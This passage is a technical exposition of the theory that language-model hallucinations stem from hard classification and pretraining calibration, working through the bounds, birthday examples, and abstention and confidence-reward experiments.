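The 2023 bound gives no reason to expect errors about systematic facts, yet language models also miscount letters and get sums wrong. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues cover both kinds of error with a single inequality. It compares generating text with sorting examples into classes, a task called classification that machine learning researchers have studied for decades. Computer scientists call this comparison a reduction because it shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. When errors far outnumber valid texts, a calibrated model that rarely errs can be used as a good classifier of valid and invalid texts, so if no good classifier exists, a calibrated model must err.

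### The Is-It-Valid problem

A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Errors can be of any kind, including spelling mistakes, wrong sums and false birthdays. As before, p is the distribution the corpus comes from, which gives no probability to errors, and p̂ is the model. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier labels each text it receives as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A classifier that tosses a coin gets half of them wrong.

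A classifier is normally trained on labelled examples of both valid and invalid texts, whereas a base model is trained only on valid ones. Kalai and colleagues also regard generation as harder than classification because, to generate only valid texts, a model must implicitly determine whether each candidate is valid.

Any language model can serve as a classifier. Look up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to a text x, and call the text valid if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread all of its probability evenly over the errors. Write m for the share of Is-It-Valid texts that this classifier gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model generates an error. Corollary 1 of the 2025 paper states that

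err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the calibration gap at the same threshold, which pretraining should make small.

### The proof

Let A be the set of texts above the threshold and B the set of all other texts. The classifier makes mistakes on valid texts in B and on errors in A. Valid texts and errors each make up half of the test, so

2m = p(B) + |A ∩ E|/|E|.

The last term is the share of all errors that lie above the threshold. The model assigns each of these errors a probability greater than 1/|E|, so this share is at most p̂(A ∩ E), the probability that the model generates one of them.

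The other term, p(B), is at most p̂(B) + δ, because p and p̂ differ by the same amount on B as on A. Part of p̂(B) belongs to valid texts. There are at most |V| of them in B, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest belongs to errors. Therefore

p(B) ≤ p̂(B ∩ E) + |V|/|E| + δ.

Adding the two limits gives 2m ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the bound.

The proof needs to subtract δ only when a model gives the texts in A more probability than they have in natural text, which is how a model can escape the bound. If the model gives them less, p(B) is smaller than p̂(B), and one could even add the difference to the bound.

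The term |V|/|E| accounts for true statements that people rarely make. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a model identical to p, which never errs. Its classifier still rejects any valid text whose probability is below the threshold, so m may be slightly above zero. Without the |V|/|E| term, the formula would then wrongly imply that the model makes errors.

### Ten birthdays

Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of ten people equally often, always in the same format. There are ten valid statements and 3,640 errors, so the threshold is 1/3,640, or about 0.000275, and |V|/|E| is 0.0027. The corpus covers only eight of the ten people. The table applies the bound to five models.

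| Model | m | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on the eight known birthdays, 20% spread over all dates for the other two people | 0.1 | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| 79% on the known birthdays, 21% spread over all dates for the other two | 0.1 | 0 | 19.7% | 20.9% |
| 100% on the known birthdays | 0.1 | 0.2 | below zero | 0% |
| Equal probability for all 3,650 statements | 0.5 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
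| Equal probability for the ten true statements | 0 | 0 | below zero | 0% |

The model that puts 20% of its probability on guesses gives each one a probability of 0.000274, just below the threshold. Its classifier rejects them all, including the two true ones, which make up 20% of natural mentions. With 21% on guesses, each has a probability of 0.000288, just above the threshold. The classifier then accepts all 730, including 728 false ones, which make up 20% of all errors. In both cases m is 0.1, although the classifiers make opposite kinds of mistakes.

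The model that treats all 3,650 statements alike yields a classifier that does no better than chance, with an error rate of about 50%. The model's own generation error rate is close to 100%, nearly twice as high, so the factor of 2 in the bound could hardly be larger.

A model that chooses evenly among the true statements would still make no errors if people mentioned some birthdays far more often than others. As Horokh and Rizzo point out, its classifier would be perfect and its δ would be zero. A model can get the frequencies of valid texts badly wrong without making errors, as long as it distinguishes valid texts from invalid ones.

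### Adding a question

Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer prompts. Each example is now a prompt c and a response r. Write V_c for the valid responses to c and E_c for the erroneous ones. In the Is-It-Valid problem, half of the examples are valid exchanges from the training distribution. The other half pair a random prompt with a random wrong response to it. The classifier accepts a response if its probability given the prompt exceeds 1/min |E_c|, where the minimum is over all prompts. The bound becomes

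err ≥ 2m − max |V_c|/min |E_c| − δ.

The proof is the same except that every sum weights prompts by how often they occur. If all the prompts ask for somebody's birthday, each has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term is then 2/364, or about 0.0055.

That term divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, so a mixture of prompts can make the bound useless. Adding one yes-or-no question to a million birthday questions reduces min |E_c| to 1. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, the term rises to at least 2, and the bound cannot be above zero. A request for a biography has the same effect because it has very many valid responses. Applying the theorem to birthday questions alone avoids this problem, but requires the model to be calibrated on those questions.

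Theorem 1 also covers only errors recognisable from the prompt and the response. Kalai and colleagues give an example that it excludes, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. They count a long response, such as a biography, as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with an invented career.

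"Why Language Models Hallucinate" assumes that training data consists of exchanges with the same prompts that users later type. The paper acknowledges that real corpora are different and says more errors are likely where the assumption fails.

### From hard classification to errors in generation

Corollary 1 and Theorem 1 hold for every error-free distribution and every model. They do not require randomly chosen facts, sparsity, regularity, or information about how the model was trained. However, they do not predict any errors without a separate reason to believe that m is large. In his talk on the paper, Vempala presented the theorem's purpose as showing that each cause of misclassification is also a cause of hallucination, since researchers understand the causes of misclassification much better.

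One cause of error is that there may be no pattern to learn. Learning theorists measure the richness of a family of classification rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Horokh and Rizzo apply it to birthdays. If each of N people is assigned one candidate date, any combination of the N resulting statements could be true. The VC dimension is therefore at least N, and the number of examples a learner needs may grow with the number of people. The rules of grammar have a much shorter description and a lower VC dimension, which fits the observation that language models rarely make grammatical mistakes.

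A high VC dimension shows that some cases in the family are hard to learn, but real birthdays may not be among them. Kalai and colleagues therefore also assume that the answers are random, and from this they derive a bound based on the singleton rate.

### Models that cannot represent the rule

A classifier can also fail on data with a clear pattern if it is the wrong type. For example, a straight line cannot separate the points inside a circle from those outside it, no matter how much training data there is. Learning theorists handle this with agnostic learning, which compares a classifier with the best one in its family without assuming that any classifier in the family is correct.

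Let G be the family of all classifiers that one can build from a given type of language model by varying its parameters and the threshold, and let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate in the family. The model's own classifier belongs to G, so m is at least opt(G), and Theorem 1 gives

err ≥ 2 opt(G) − max |V_c|/min |E_c| − δ.

No amount of training data can lower opt(G). One can sometimes calculate it for a small, simple type of model. Nobody knows its value for a modern network with hundreds of billions of parameters, and it may well be close to zero for many kinds of text. The formula also doesn't cover a network that could represent the rule but ended training with poor parameters.

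Theorem 3 concerns pure multiple-choice questions, which have exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. If every question has at least C options, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) opt(G).

For example, if the best classifier in the family gets 20% of examples wrong and every question has four options, any model of that type answers at least 30% of the questions incorrectly. The formula does not contain δ, so a model that cannot abstain is subject to this bound even if it is badly calibrated.

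The proof picks the threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so a response with probability 0.7 is above the threshold with probability 0.7. The classifier therefore rejects the right answer as often as the model fails to give it, which on average contributes err/2 to the misclassification rate. It accepts each wrong answer with the probability that the model gives it. Since the test spreads its weight over at least C − 1 wrong answers, this contributes at most err/(2(C − 1)). The average misclassification rate is therefore at most err × C/(2(C − 1)). Some threshold does at least as well as the average, which gives the theorem.

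Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. Their example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two possible answers, "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts from only the last two words, which are "out of" in both prompts. If it answers "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time after the "She" prompt and 70% of the time after the "He" prompt. Its average error rate is 50% whatever proportions it uses. The theorem gives the same figure, because C is 2 and opt(G), the lowest error rate a trigram classifier can achieve, is 1/2.

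A model would have to look back eight words to see the pronoun. But the data it needs grows exponentially with sequence length, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³⁶ sequences of nine words. Transformers avoid this problem because they don't keep a separate count for every sequence.

### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

Kalai and colleagues also attribute some errors of recent chatbots to a poor underlying model. In May 2025 they asked chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has 1, and told them to reply with just the number. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7.

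Missing facts cannot explain the miscounts, since the word is in the question. One difficulty is that the models receive text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, if the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task.

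The comparison does not show which part of R1 made the difference. The instruction to give only the number prevented V3 from spelling out the word, whereas R1 could do so before answering. This distinction does not matter for the theorem, because p̂ covers the whole process from prompt to response.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask whether a model whose answer violates a constraint in the prompt lacked some knowledge or had the relevant information and drew the wrong inference. The reduction leaves this question open, because both failures raise m and the bound is the same for either. But missing knowledge calls for more data, while wrong inferences call for better reasoning.

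### Codes, trick questions and errors in the data

Some rules are too hard to apply, even for a model that could represent them in principle. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, each prompt asks the model to decrypt a message without the key. The key determines the answer, so the answer is not arbitrary. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient program can tell a correct decryption from a random message much better than chance.

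They say that a classifier β-breaks the code if it gets at most (1 − β)/2 of the examples wrong, so a β of 0 means pure chance and a β of 1 means a perfect score. If the model's classifier does not β-break a code with |M| possible messages, Theorem 1 implies

err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ.

With a million messages and a β of 0.01, the model's rate of wrong decryptions is at least 99% minus δ. The code's security applies to the model because a computer can usually calculate p̂(x) quickly, which makes the model's classifier an efficient program. A code that resists all efficient programs therefore resists this classifier.

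Kalai and colleagues offer an analogy instead of a theorem for distribution shift, where users ask questions unlike those in the corpus. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" Questions like this may be rare in the corpus, and some models get them wrong.

Theorem 1 still holds here, because p need not be the distribution on which the model trained. But the argument for a small δ no longer applies, since training reduced the loss on a different kind of text. Suppose the possible answers are "lead", "feathers" and "the same", and a model gives "lead" a probability of 90% and "the same" 10%. Its classifier accepts "lead" and rejects "the same", which is the right answer, so 2m is 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 for |V|/|E| and 0.9 for δ gives a lower bound of 10% on the error rate, although the model is wrong 90% of the time.

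The theorem does not cover errors in the training data. Kalai and colleagues do not treat them formally because they consider the parallel between classification and generation obvious here. A classifier trained on wrong labels reproduces them, just as a base model trained on conspiracy theories and common misconceptions generates more of them. Post-training can reduce such errors.

### What the bound adds to knowing that a model errs

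The classifier in the theorem comes from the model itself, which makes the argument look circular. For a model that one can already test, it adds little. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of what a model generates, so everything else it generates from below the threshold is an error:

err ≥ p̂(B) − |V|/|E|.

For the model in the birthday example that puts 20% of its probability on guesses, this gives the same 19.7% as Corollary 1 without using classification, natural text or calibration.

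The reduction is informative when one can show that m is large without looking at the model. This is possible for random facts missing from the corpus, for secure codes, and for types of model too simple to represent a rule. In each case, a result about a class of classifiers applies to the one built from the model.

Haupt (2025) raises a similar doubt in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, slides for a talk at Stanford. He accepts that δ and |V|/|E| are small, but is less convinced that classification is hard. The doubt is justified for most of what people ask language models. Nobody has independently shown that it is hard for a classifier built from a modern model to tell good legal advice from bad, or working code from broken code.

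In a blog post, *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Russ Abbott objects to OpenAI's summary of the work. He thinks OpenAI confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements, and then uses this confusion to claim it has found the source of hallucinations. The theorem keeps the two separate, because pretraining rewards matching natural text, and validity enters only through the labels in the Is-It-Valid test, which the model is never given. Abbott's objection does apply to the abstract of the 2025 paper, where hallucinations are described as errors that "originate simply as errors in binary classification". A base model doesn't classify anything when it generates text. The proof links the error rates of generation and classification, but doesn't show that one process causes the other.

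Horokh and Rizzo describe the classifier built from the model as only "one choice of classifier", and a separate one might do much better. With access to a register of births, it could label every birthday correctly while the model kept guessing. This is consistent with the theorem. If every classifier does badly, the model's own must too, and a calibrated model must err. But the existence of a good classifier does not guarantee that the model generates few errors.

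A classifier would let developers check each output and remove errors before a user sees it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activations contain signals about whether its answers are accurate, and a classifier could use these signals.

In the birthday example, even the model's own classifier would be enough to remove the errors, because it rejects every guess when the model puts 20% of its probability on guesses. Discarding the rejected outputs leaves only the eight known birthdays, and the error rate falls to zero. But the filtered model has a δ of 0.2, because it never mentions the other two people.

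### The choice of errors

The bound also depends on which texts count as plausible errors. Suppose 36,400 absurd statements, such as births on the 45th of March, are added to the ten-birthday example, and the model gives them zero probability. The number of possible errors rises to 40,040 and the threshold drops to about 0.000025, so all 730 guesses are now above it. But the 728 false guesses make up only 1.8% of the enlarged set of errors, and the classifier correctly rejects the absurd statements. The lower bound falls from 19.7% to 1.8%, although the model still errs 19.9% of the time.

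Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only plausible texts. They also describe a version of the theorem with a third class, nonsense, which counts as error when the model generates it but does not appear in the Is-It-Valid test. Moving the absurd birthdays into this class restores the bound of 19.7%. The theorem holds for any division of the invalid texts into errors and nonsense, so one can choose the division that gives the highest bound. But if the model can generate nonsense, the bound applies to falsehoods and nonsense together, so the errors it guarantees could all be nonsense.

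In the supplement to their peer-reviewed 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues prove the singleton, multiple-choice and trigram results with the same bounds as in the preprint and almost the same wording. Theorem 1 of the preprint is Theorem 2 in the supplement, and the multiple-choice result is Theorem 4.

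## The bound for questions that may be answered "I don't know"

The reduction gives a useful bound only when one can show that every classifier does badly, including the one built from the model. Kalai and colleagues show this for questions whose answers are random. This gives a new version of the 2023 bound that covers prompts and allows for "I don't know" (IDK) as a valid answer.

### Questions with random answers

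The Arbitrary Facts model starts from a set of prompts, such as requests for different people's birthdays. Prompt c occurs with probability μ(c) and has a set R_c of possible answers, in this case 365 dates. The correct answer, a_c, is drawn uniformly at random from R_c, independently for each prompt. Each training example pairs a prompt with a response, which is a_c with probability α_c and IDK otherwise. The valid responses are a_c and IDK, and the set of errors, E_c, contains the other 364 dates.

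Only the correct answers and the choice of training examples are random. The rest is fixed, so a learning algorithm may know in advance how often each question comes up and how often people decline to answer it. Birthdays fit the model well but not perfectly, because twins share a birthday and some dates are more common than others. The model also allows only one way to write each answer, which a prompt can ensure by specifying a date format. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact can be worded in several ways.

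### The singleton rate

A prompt is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, not counting IDK responses. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples, including those with IDK responses.

Suppose there are ten examples about six people. Three give Ann's birthday, two give Ben's, one gives Carl's and one gives Dora's. The other three have the response IDK, one to the same question about Dora and one each to questions about Eve and Finn. Carl and Dora are the singletons, so sr is 2/10. Counting every prompt-response pair that appears once would give 5/10, because the three IDK responses are about different people and would each count too.

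The monofact rate counts statements, whereas the singleton rate counts questions. The two rates are equal in this model if IDK counts as a document without a factoid, because each question has only one correct answer. They would differ for a question with several correct answers, such as "Where has Alexa Wilkins eaten?" If two examples named different restaurants, there would be two monofacts but no singleton.

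The singleton rate estimates a version of the missing mass, MM, which is the probability that the next example answers a question that no training example has answered. An IDK response to a new question does not count towards MM.

### Theorem 2

According to Theorem 2 of the preprint, which is Theorem 3 in the *Nature* article, any algorithm that learns from N examples produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

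with probability at least 99% over the random answers and the random choice of examples. As in the reduction, err is the model's error rate, and δ is its calibration gap at the threshold 1/min |E_c|.

The same theorem gives an upper limit. There is an efficient algorithm whose model has a δ of zero and, again with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max |E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

This algorithm memorises every answer in its corpus. On questions that the corpus answers, it outputs the answer or IDK with the same probabilities as the source. On any other question, it outputs IDK with probability 1 − α_c and otherwise picks an answer from R_c at random. It is calibrated at every threshold, not only at the one in the theorem, because all its guesses for a given prompt have the same probability and so lie on the same side of any threshold.

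Unlike the procedure behind the 2023 upper limit, this algorithm achieves the lowest possible expected cross-entropy. The corpus contains no information about the missing answers, so no algorithm can do better than to spread its guesses evenly. The algorithm requires the value of α_c for questions that are not in the corpus. The model of arbitrary facts allows this, but a real developer could only estimate the value.

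### Why no classifier beats a coin toss

Each prompt has two valid responses, so the reduction gives

err ≥ 2m − 2/min |E_c| − δ,

where m is the rate at which the model's classifier mislabels texts in the Is-It-Valid test. The rest of the proof shows that 2m is at least about sr.

If the corpus never answers a question, the model cannot depend on the correct answer, so one can imagine drawing that answer after training. The classifier's label for every possible answer is then fixed before the draw. Kalai and colleagues call this late draw the "key trick", and it resembles the reversed order of world and corpus in the 2023 proof.

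If the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates for somebody's birthday, it has a 265/365 (about 73%) chance of rejecting the correct one. On average, it accepts 100/365 (about 27%) of the wrong dates. With valid answers and errors weighted equally, its expected rate of mistakes is the average of these two figures, or 50%. Accepting more dates would make it less likely to reject the correct one but more likely to accept wrong ones, and these effects cancel exactly, so the expected rate would stay at 50%.

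To combine the unanswered questions, the proof weights each by μ(c)α_c, the probability that an example contains both the question and an answer to it. These weights add up to MM, so the expected value of 2m is at least MM.

A classifier could still, by luck, do much better than expected if one question accounted for most of MM. However, a question that people answer often is almost certain to have an answer in the corpus. With 100 million examples, it is very unlikely that any unanswered question has a weight above about one in four million. The total is therefore a sum of many small, independent contributions, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that such a sum is unlikely to fall far below its average.

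The final step replaces the missing mass (MM) with the singleton rate (sr). Kalai and colleagues first relabel all IDK examples as a single item, because IDK responses to different questions would otherwise count as different items and the Good–Turing results would not apply directly. This item adds at most one to the count of items seen once. It could noticeably distort the missing mass only if IDK were common in the source but absent from the corpus, which is very unlikely. For 100 million examples, sr and MM differ by at most 0.0011 with 99% confidence.

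### The bound for birthdays

The table applies both limits to birthday questions with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

| Training examples | Sample-size term | Lower bound on errors | Upper limit for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem gives no information unless over 90% of the examples are singletons. Much of the sample-size term comes from rounding that simplifies the formula. With the sharper expressions from the middle of the proof, the term would be 0.25, 0.027 and 0.003 for the three sizes. This would raise the lower bound for a million examples from 7.7% to 16.7%.

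The 2023 formula gives no lower bound in any of these cases. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, for the chance of lucky guesses, whereas Theorem 2 subtracts 2/364, or about 0.005. The 0.82 is a best case that assumes strict regularity, which birthdays violate in the same way as the meals example. If the corpus covers 80% of the people, the regularity parameter r is about 5 and the 2023 formula subtracts about 4.

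Most of the improvement comes from how the two proofs treat lucky guesses. The average shortfall that Kalai and Vempala allowed was also only about 2/364, but they used Markov's inequality, which multiplied it by 150, to cover the case where lucky guesses cluster. In the 2025 setting, the prompts determine how often each person comes up, and the answers are independent, so the number of lucky guesses stays close to its average. Someone who guesses the birthdays of 10,000 strangers will get about 27 right and almost never more than 50.

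Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% makes the 2023 term a hundred times as large, but with a million examples it increases the sample-size term in Theorem 2 only from 0.12 to 0.14.

These gains depend on the strong assumption of independence. Das and Srivastava's result does not require this assumption, and it guaranteed an error rate of 14% for a model that puts 20% of its probability on unseen birthday statements. That is not far below the 18% here.

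The 2023 formula sometimes gives the higher bound. At 100 million examples, the new formula's sample-size term is more than 20 times as large, so if both models are perfectly calibrated, the 2023 bound is higher for facts with more than about 21,000 false alternatives, such as who ate what and where. Neither formula is much use for questions with few possible answers. A question about the day of the week on which somebody was born has only six wrong answers, so Theorem 2 subtracts 2/6. With a singleton rate of 20%, this leaves no lower bound, although the memorising algorithm would get about 17% of such questions wrong.

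### Why abstentions in the corpus do not remove the bound

Theorem 2 holds for any values of α_c, so Kalai and colleagues concluded that adding "I don't know" responses to the corpus would not resolve most hallucinations.

A corpus of 100 million birthday questions, all answered, might have a singleton rate of 20%. If people instead answered "I don't know" 30% of the time, regardless of whom the question was about, the remaining 70 million answers would cover no more people than before. At least about 20% of future answers would therefore still concern someone whose birthday is missing from the corpus. Since only 70% of examples would contain an answer, the singleton rate would be at least about 14%.

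The memorising algorithm then abstains on 30% of questions about Einstein, whose birthday it has memorised, and on the same share of questions about people whose birthdays it hasn't. About 20% or more of the dates it gives are still wrong. The abstentions lower the overall error rate only by reducing the number of answers.

People write "I don't know" because they lack the answer themselves, while the gaps in a model's knowledge depend on which examples happened to enter its training corpus. A base model can learn from the corpus how often people abstain on a question, but that frequency is a poor guide to whether the corpus contained the answer.

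The match is better if people mostly abstain on questions about obscure individuals. Suppose half of all questions are about obscure individuals, so many that hardly any comes up twice, and people answer only a tenth of these questions. The singleton rate is then about 5%. The memorising algorithm abstains on 90% of the questions about obscure individuals, and its overall error rate is also about 5%, but nearly every date it gives for these individuals is wrong.

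Abstentions in the source eliminate errors about a question only if nobody ever answers it. Such a question has an α_c of zero, so it can never be a singleton, and the memorising algorithm always abstains on it. A model could instead abstain on every question left unanswered in its corpus, but its δ would then be about as large as the singleton rate.

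## How a model can avoid the bound: abstention and miscalibration

Moving the error rate to the other side of Theorem 2 turns the bound into a lower limit on miscalibration:

δ ≥ sr − 2/min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − err.

With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the right side is 18% minus the error rate. A model that gets only 1% of birthday questions wrong must therefore have a δ of at least 0.17. The formula gives the minimum δ that a low error rate requires, but not a way to achieve that rate.

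### A model that abstains on every unseen question

Suppose people always answer birthday questions, and a corpus covers 80% of future questions. A model that gives the correct date for every person in the corpus and says "I don't know" (IDK) for everyone else never makes an error.

The abstaining model's δ is 0.2, the same as for the model that only repeats its corpus. Everything it generates is above the threshold, but only 80% of natural examples are. The other 20% are dates for people about whom it abstains, so δ equals the missing mass.

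Other ways of handling the unseen 20% give different combinations of error and miscalibration. All the models in the table answer the known questions correctly. The last column shows whether the dates they give are right as often as their confidence implies.

| Response to unseen questions | Error rate | δ | Confidence matches accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.9% | 0 | Yes |
| IDK half the time, otherwise a random date | 10.0% | 0.10 | Yes |
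| Always IDK | 0% | 0.20 | Yes |
| Always 1 January | 19.9% | 0.20 | No |

Each percentage point of error that the model removes by abstaining adds about one point of miscalibration. The model that always answers "1 January" has the same δ as the one that abstains, yet it errs as often as the one that guesses at random. Miscalibration is necessary for avoiding errors on arbitrary facts, but it does not prevent them. (Repeating some training examples is another way to induce it.)

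Pretraining penalizes abstention when the source gives a date for an unseen person. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9, while a model that puts 99% on IDK and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5. Getting a model to abstain more often than the corpus does therefore has to involve post-training or software around the model. Abstention also reduces breadth, since the model never states the missing birthdays.

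### Matching the corpus and knowing what one knows

The abstaining model is badly calibrated in the sense of the theorems, but its confidence matches its accuracy, because it gives every date with full confidence and every date is right. The theorems require such a model to be miscalibrated in their sense, but they don't limit how well its confidence can match its accuracy.

A more useful model can have a larger δ. Suppose people answer birthday questions only 70% of the time, regardless of whom the question is about, but the corpus contains answers to 80% of the questions. A model that abstains as often as people do on known questions, and always abstains on unknown ones, has a δ of 0.14. If it instead answers every known question, δ rises to 0.38. Users would presumably prefer the second model, although it imitates the corpus less closely.

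Kalai and colleagues propose a knowledge-based standard called behavioural calibration. For any confidence threshold t stated in the prompt, a behaviourally calibrated model answers if its chance of being right exceeds t and abstains otherwise. One sentence in the preprint mistakenly reverses this rule, with IDK where the chance is "greater than the target". In his talk, Vempala gave the intended rule of abstaining when confidence is below the target.

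An auditor can test this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model does not have to report a number, and the auditor does not have to add up probabilities over all the ways to phrase an answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, set two conditions. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a model meets them if more than 75% of the answers it gives are right and fewer than 75% of the answers it withholds would have been right. A model that abstains too readily fails the second condition.

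Both conditions concern averages, so a model can meet them while misjudging particular questions. If half of its answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 60% chance, 77.5% are right overall and the model meets the first condition, although it should have withheld the answers with a 60% chance.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even if post-training can teach a model to abstain, chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or IDK. Their Observation 1 states that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring. Some response must earn the point, so whatever the model's beliefs, at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring. Even a birthday guessed at random has an expected score of 1/365, while IDK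 always scores zero.

How much guessing raises a model's score depends on the question format. Suppose two models each know the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, and one abstains on the rest while the other guesses. If the remaining 200 questions ask for birthdays, guessing adds about 0.5 correct answers on average and about 199 errors. If they are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing adds an average of 50 correct answers and 150 errors. The guesser then scores 85% against the other model's 80%, which could put it well ahead on a leaderboard.

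Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential tests in 2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know" (IDK). The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that IDK may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten tests use language models as graders, and these may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

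The survey shows what the tests reward, but not how much the scores influence the training of commercial models. There is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning, which often uses the same right-or-wrong grade as its reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other sets of questions, the model's accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its average calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

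On HotpotQA itself, however, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore do not always worsen calibration; in this experiment, they did so on questions unlike those in training.

### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

A test can reward abstention by subtracting points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, IDK earn 0 and a wrong answer lose λ points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

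q − λ(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ). To make t the break-even point, set λ = t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering then becomes (q − t)/(1 − t), so answering beats abstaining exactly when q exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right | At an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
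| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile when confidence is above two thirds.

Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Many tests for hallucination also penalise errors, but most do not state the penalty in their instructions. A model then cannot adjust its caution to the penalty, and the best degree of caution for one penalty is wrong for another. Kalai and colleagues want every question to include its threshold. A single model can then be the best at all thresholds, so developers need not agree on which threshold is right.

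Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties ignore how a model distributes its uncertainty. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 60%, but one puts the other 40% on a wrong answer and the other puts it on "I don't know". A test that scores only each model's most likely response would give both full marks, even though the first model would give users a wrong answer 40% of the time if its answers were sampled. Burns proposes a score based on the whole distribution. Sampling many answers to each question and applying the penalty to all of them would also expose the difference.

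### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues used the same idea in training. Their model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, whereas a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

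The reward does not favor answers that are certain to be wrong, even though the model can give them a perfectly accurate confidence of zero. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the best confidence to report is q, and the expected reward is then q². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty, another standard measure, can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

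The reward of Damani and colleagues can be derived from the penalty for errors. Wu and colleagues started from a rescaled version of the threshold rule, assumed that the model answers whenever its stated confidence reaches the threshold, and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result, 2cy − c², is the same reward in another form, so a model trained to maximise it is trained for all thresholds rather than for a single one.

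Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both relevant paragraphs from some of them. Accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward, and calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six other sets of questions, accuracy was slightly higher (56.2% against 53.9%), and calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

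Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one variant on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. It became the best calibrated of their models, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what it had learned.

Wu and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, obtained similar results with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. With the Brier reward, the model solved 39.5% of the problems and had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 36.1% and 0.56 with the right-or-wrong reward. They also tested a rule of answering only when confidence was 50% or more, counting a decision as right if the model gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. The share of right decisions rose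 from 39% to 78%.

### Training models to follow a stated threshold

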